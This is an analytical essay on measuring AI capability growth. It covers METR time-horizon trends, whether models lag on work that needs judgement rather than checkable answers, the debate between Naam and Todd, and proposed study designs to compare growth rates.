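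*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is a larger update for METR with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with three- or fourfold under METR's earlier long-run estimate of one doubling every six or seven months.

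In January, Cotra had put only a 20% chance on the best horizon exceeding a working week (about 40 hours) by the end of 2026.

### How well the data pin down the level and the rate

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

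An error that affects every task equally doesn't change the growth rate. If METR's experts took twice as long as they should have on every task, every model's horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affects only the long tasks does change the growth rate. METR's note reports a colleague's concern that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent mistake in estimating them could distort the apparent acceleration. Faisal reports that human times in the November set are mostly estimates too.

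Even if time horizons double at a steady rate, the difficulty of the tasks AI can do may also not rise steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks hardly became harder for AI as the time humans needed for them rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but beyond that their difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of the time. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

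Lewis (2026) makes the general version of this objection in *General capability*. Saying that AI is improving quickly or hitting a wall requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, and Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. This is a serious problem for comparing growth on LMCA, where the score is a correlation, with growth on a chart measured in hours. It matters less for estimating when models will reach a fixed standard, such as the level of a human expert.

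### The judgement tasks in METR's update

In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

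Those two statements are hard to reconcile. According to the summary of Faisal's article, no model cleared the bar, but the article itself repeats the rating for Opus 5.5. Perhaps METR's bar was a minimum standard of competence, and a design could reach it without being worth using. A researcher might give a student's proposal a pass without intending to run the study. If so, the designs were still not very useful, but they had clearly improved in a year.

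Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test was probably LMCA, the collection of rated arguments described earlier, which METR (2026) had used in September as one of five tasks to assess Opus 5.5 before its release. Models that could do a week's worth of checkable work were still worse than experts at a judgement that usually takes a person 5 to 15 minutes, a result that a time horizon for software would not have predicted.

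The evidence is thin, because METR has only a few judgement tasks. METR's Matt Putz, quoted by Faisal, says such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but thought much more work was needed. He was not surprised that models fell short.

### Work that passes its tests but isn't acceptable

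Software allows a more direct comparison, because a program and a person can grade the same work. METR found that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Their reasons included poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions.

If a model passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers accept half of those fixes, only 40% of its attempts produce a fix they would use. Maintainers also reject some human work, so a fair comparison would need them to judge fixes by people too, without being told whether a person or a model wrote each one. Even so, the result shows something that the benchmark's score could not, because the tests don't check whether the next programmer will be able to understand the code.

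Progress on SWE-bench may be real even if maintainers reject many of the fixes that pass its tests. Suppose a model's pass rate rises from 40% to 80%. If maintainers accept half of the passing fixes both times, the usable share doubles too, from 20% to 40%. If they accept half at first and three-quarters later, it triples to 60%. But if developers trained the model to satisfy tests at the expense of everything else, acceptance might fall to a quarter, leaving the usable share at 20%. The pass rate is the same in all three cases, so evaluators would have to repeat the human review with newer models to tell which applies.

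Developers train heavily on checkable tasks, which is another reason to expect tests built from such tasks to overstate ability. METR's note points out that, to avoid this, an evaluator would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers' own, which is hard.

OpenAI also found that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original set, according to Newsroom America's summary of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) gives some of the figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

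A success rate of 46% at two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, far less than a working week. Checkability is only one of several things that make a task hard for a model. Agents did badly on inference code, which is fairly easy to test because a program can measure whether its output is right and how fast it runs. They did much better at monitoring training runs, which sounds more like a matter of judgement. The inference tasks may have been longer or required more knowledge of OpenAI's systems.

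### Naam's case that real work lags behind

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. Like other critics of checkable benchmarks, he thinks the tasks chosen for these benchmarks leave out much of the messiness of real work.

Naam compares the companies' reported performance with the horizons predicted by the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. At a success rate of 80%, the predicted horizon is 33 times as long as the actual one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Faisal puts the actual horizons at 16 minutes, after adjustment, for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than predicted by either METR's trend or AI 2027,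 a well-known scenario of rapid progress.

The comparison at 80% is fragile because some of the tasks that employees assign may be impossible for any model, which would greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks were impossible for the model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, and it performed as before on the rest, its 80% horizon would fall to 30 minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only to 5.6 hours. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum, and the adjusted figure for OpenAI may already allow for part of it. Impossible tasks could explain much of the 33- to 41-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

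Some of Naam's larger ratios also include possible differences between models. He reports an expected frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That ratio combines the gap between benchmarks and real work with any difference between the best model available and the ones OpenAI's staff were using. The ratio of 33 is the better measure of the gap between benchmarks and real work because it compares results for the same models.

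Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasts, but it rests on only a few months of data. Employees also tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers' agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If staff give agents messier two-hour tasks in October than in June, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the agents' ability.

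### Todd's case that the gap is a delay

Todd argues that people who dismiss AI's progress on hard-to-check work confuse being worse at it with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on such work. He says tasks differ in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods still work on the harder-to-check ones but take longer. He also thinks some of what models learn from checkable tasks carries over.

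Besides Harvey's benchmark and the creative writing ratings, Todd cites LMCA and TasteVal. If the trend since 2023 continues on LMCA, models would match experts in the first half of 2028. On TasteVal, progress sped up around the start of 2026. Todd also says that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and that about a fifth of books are now more than 25% AI-generated.

The figures for spending and books are the weakest part of the case. They show that people use AI for this work, but a publisher may choose an AI-written book because it is cheap, and a law firm may be paying for document searches. The test results are better evidence of ability, though a similar selection bias affects them. Todd can only cite kinds of judgement that someone has managed to score, and models may improve fastest on those. TasteVal, for instance, chose research problems with a clear numerical result.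 Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though still fast.

Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### A lower level or a slower rate

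Naam and Todd disagree less about the present than their titles suggest. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings. If horizons for real work double every 3.6 months, as METR's do, that would take 18 months, and closing a 41-fold gap would take 19. Naam's figures for the current gap are therefore compatible with Todd's claim that harder-to-check work is a couple of years behind. They disagree about whether horizons for real work are growing at a similar rate to METR's.

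Suppose the horizon for checkable work is now 32 times the horizon for work that needs judgement, and that it doubles every four months. A single measurement today would give the same result whether the horizon for judgement doubles every four months or every eight, but the consequences are very different. If it doubles every four months, the gap stays at 32 times, and judgement reaches today's checkable level in 20 months. If it doubles every eight months, reaching that level takes 40 months, and the gap widens to about 90 times after one year.

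Naam's few months of data are too short a period to measure the difference. In four months, the gap in the second case would widen by a factor of only 1.4, while the typical error on a single horizon, according to METR's note, is a factor of about two in each direction. Comparing two growth rates involves four horizons, one for each kind of work at the start and the end. If their errors were independent, the combined error would be a factor of about four, and the gap would take 16 months to widen that much. Models tested on the same tasks partly share their errors, so less time might be enough, but only if the tasks stay the same.

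That requirement rules out ordinary usage records, because the tasks in them change along with the models. A better study would give several generations of models the same private set of real assignments, such as research plans or legal memos, and measure how long each assignment takes a person. Experts would grade all the work together, without knowing which model or person had produced it, so that their standards couldn't drift between generations. The evaluators would also need a matching set of checkable tasks that take people equally long. If the gap between the two sets stayed constant across generations, models would be behind on judgement but improving at it as fast as on checkable tasks. If the gap widened, they would be improving at judgement more slowly.

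METR tried part of this design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigning people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, harder assignments can't explain the result. However, a program could measure the script's running time, so the pilot provides a rate for checkable work only. Repeating it with a task such as planning a research project, and having experts grade each participant's drafts blind, would provide a comparable rate for work without a single checkable answer.

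Companies may already have data that would help. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish the kind of detail that OpenAI has published. Publication might not end the argument, since much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations.
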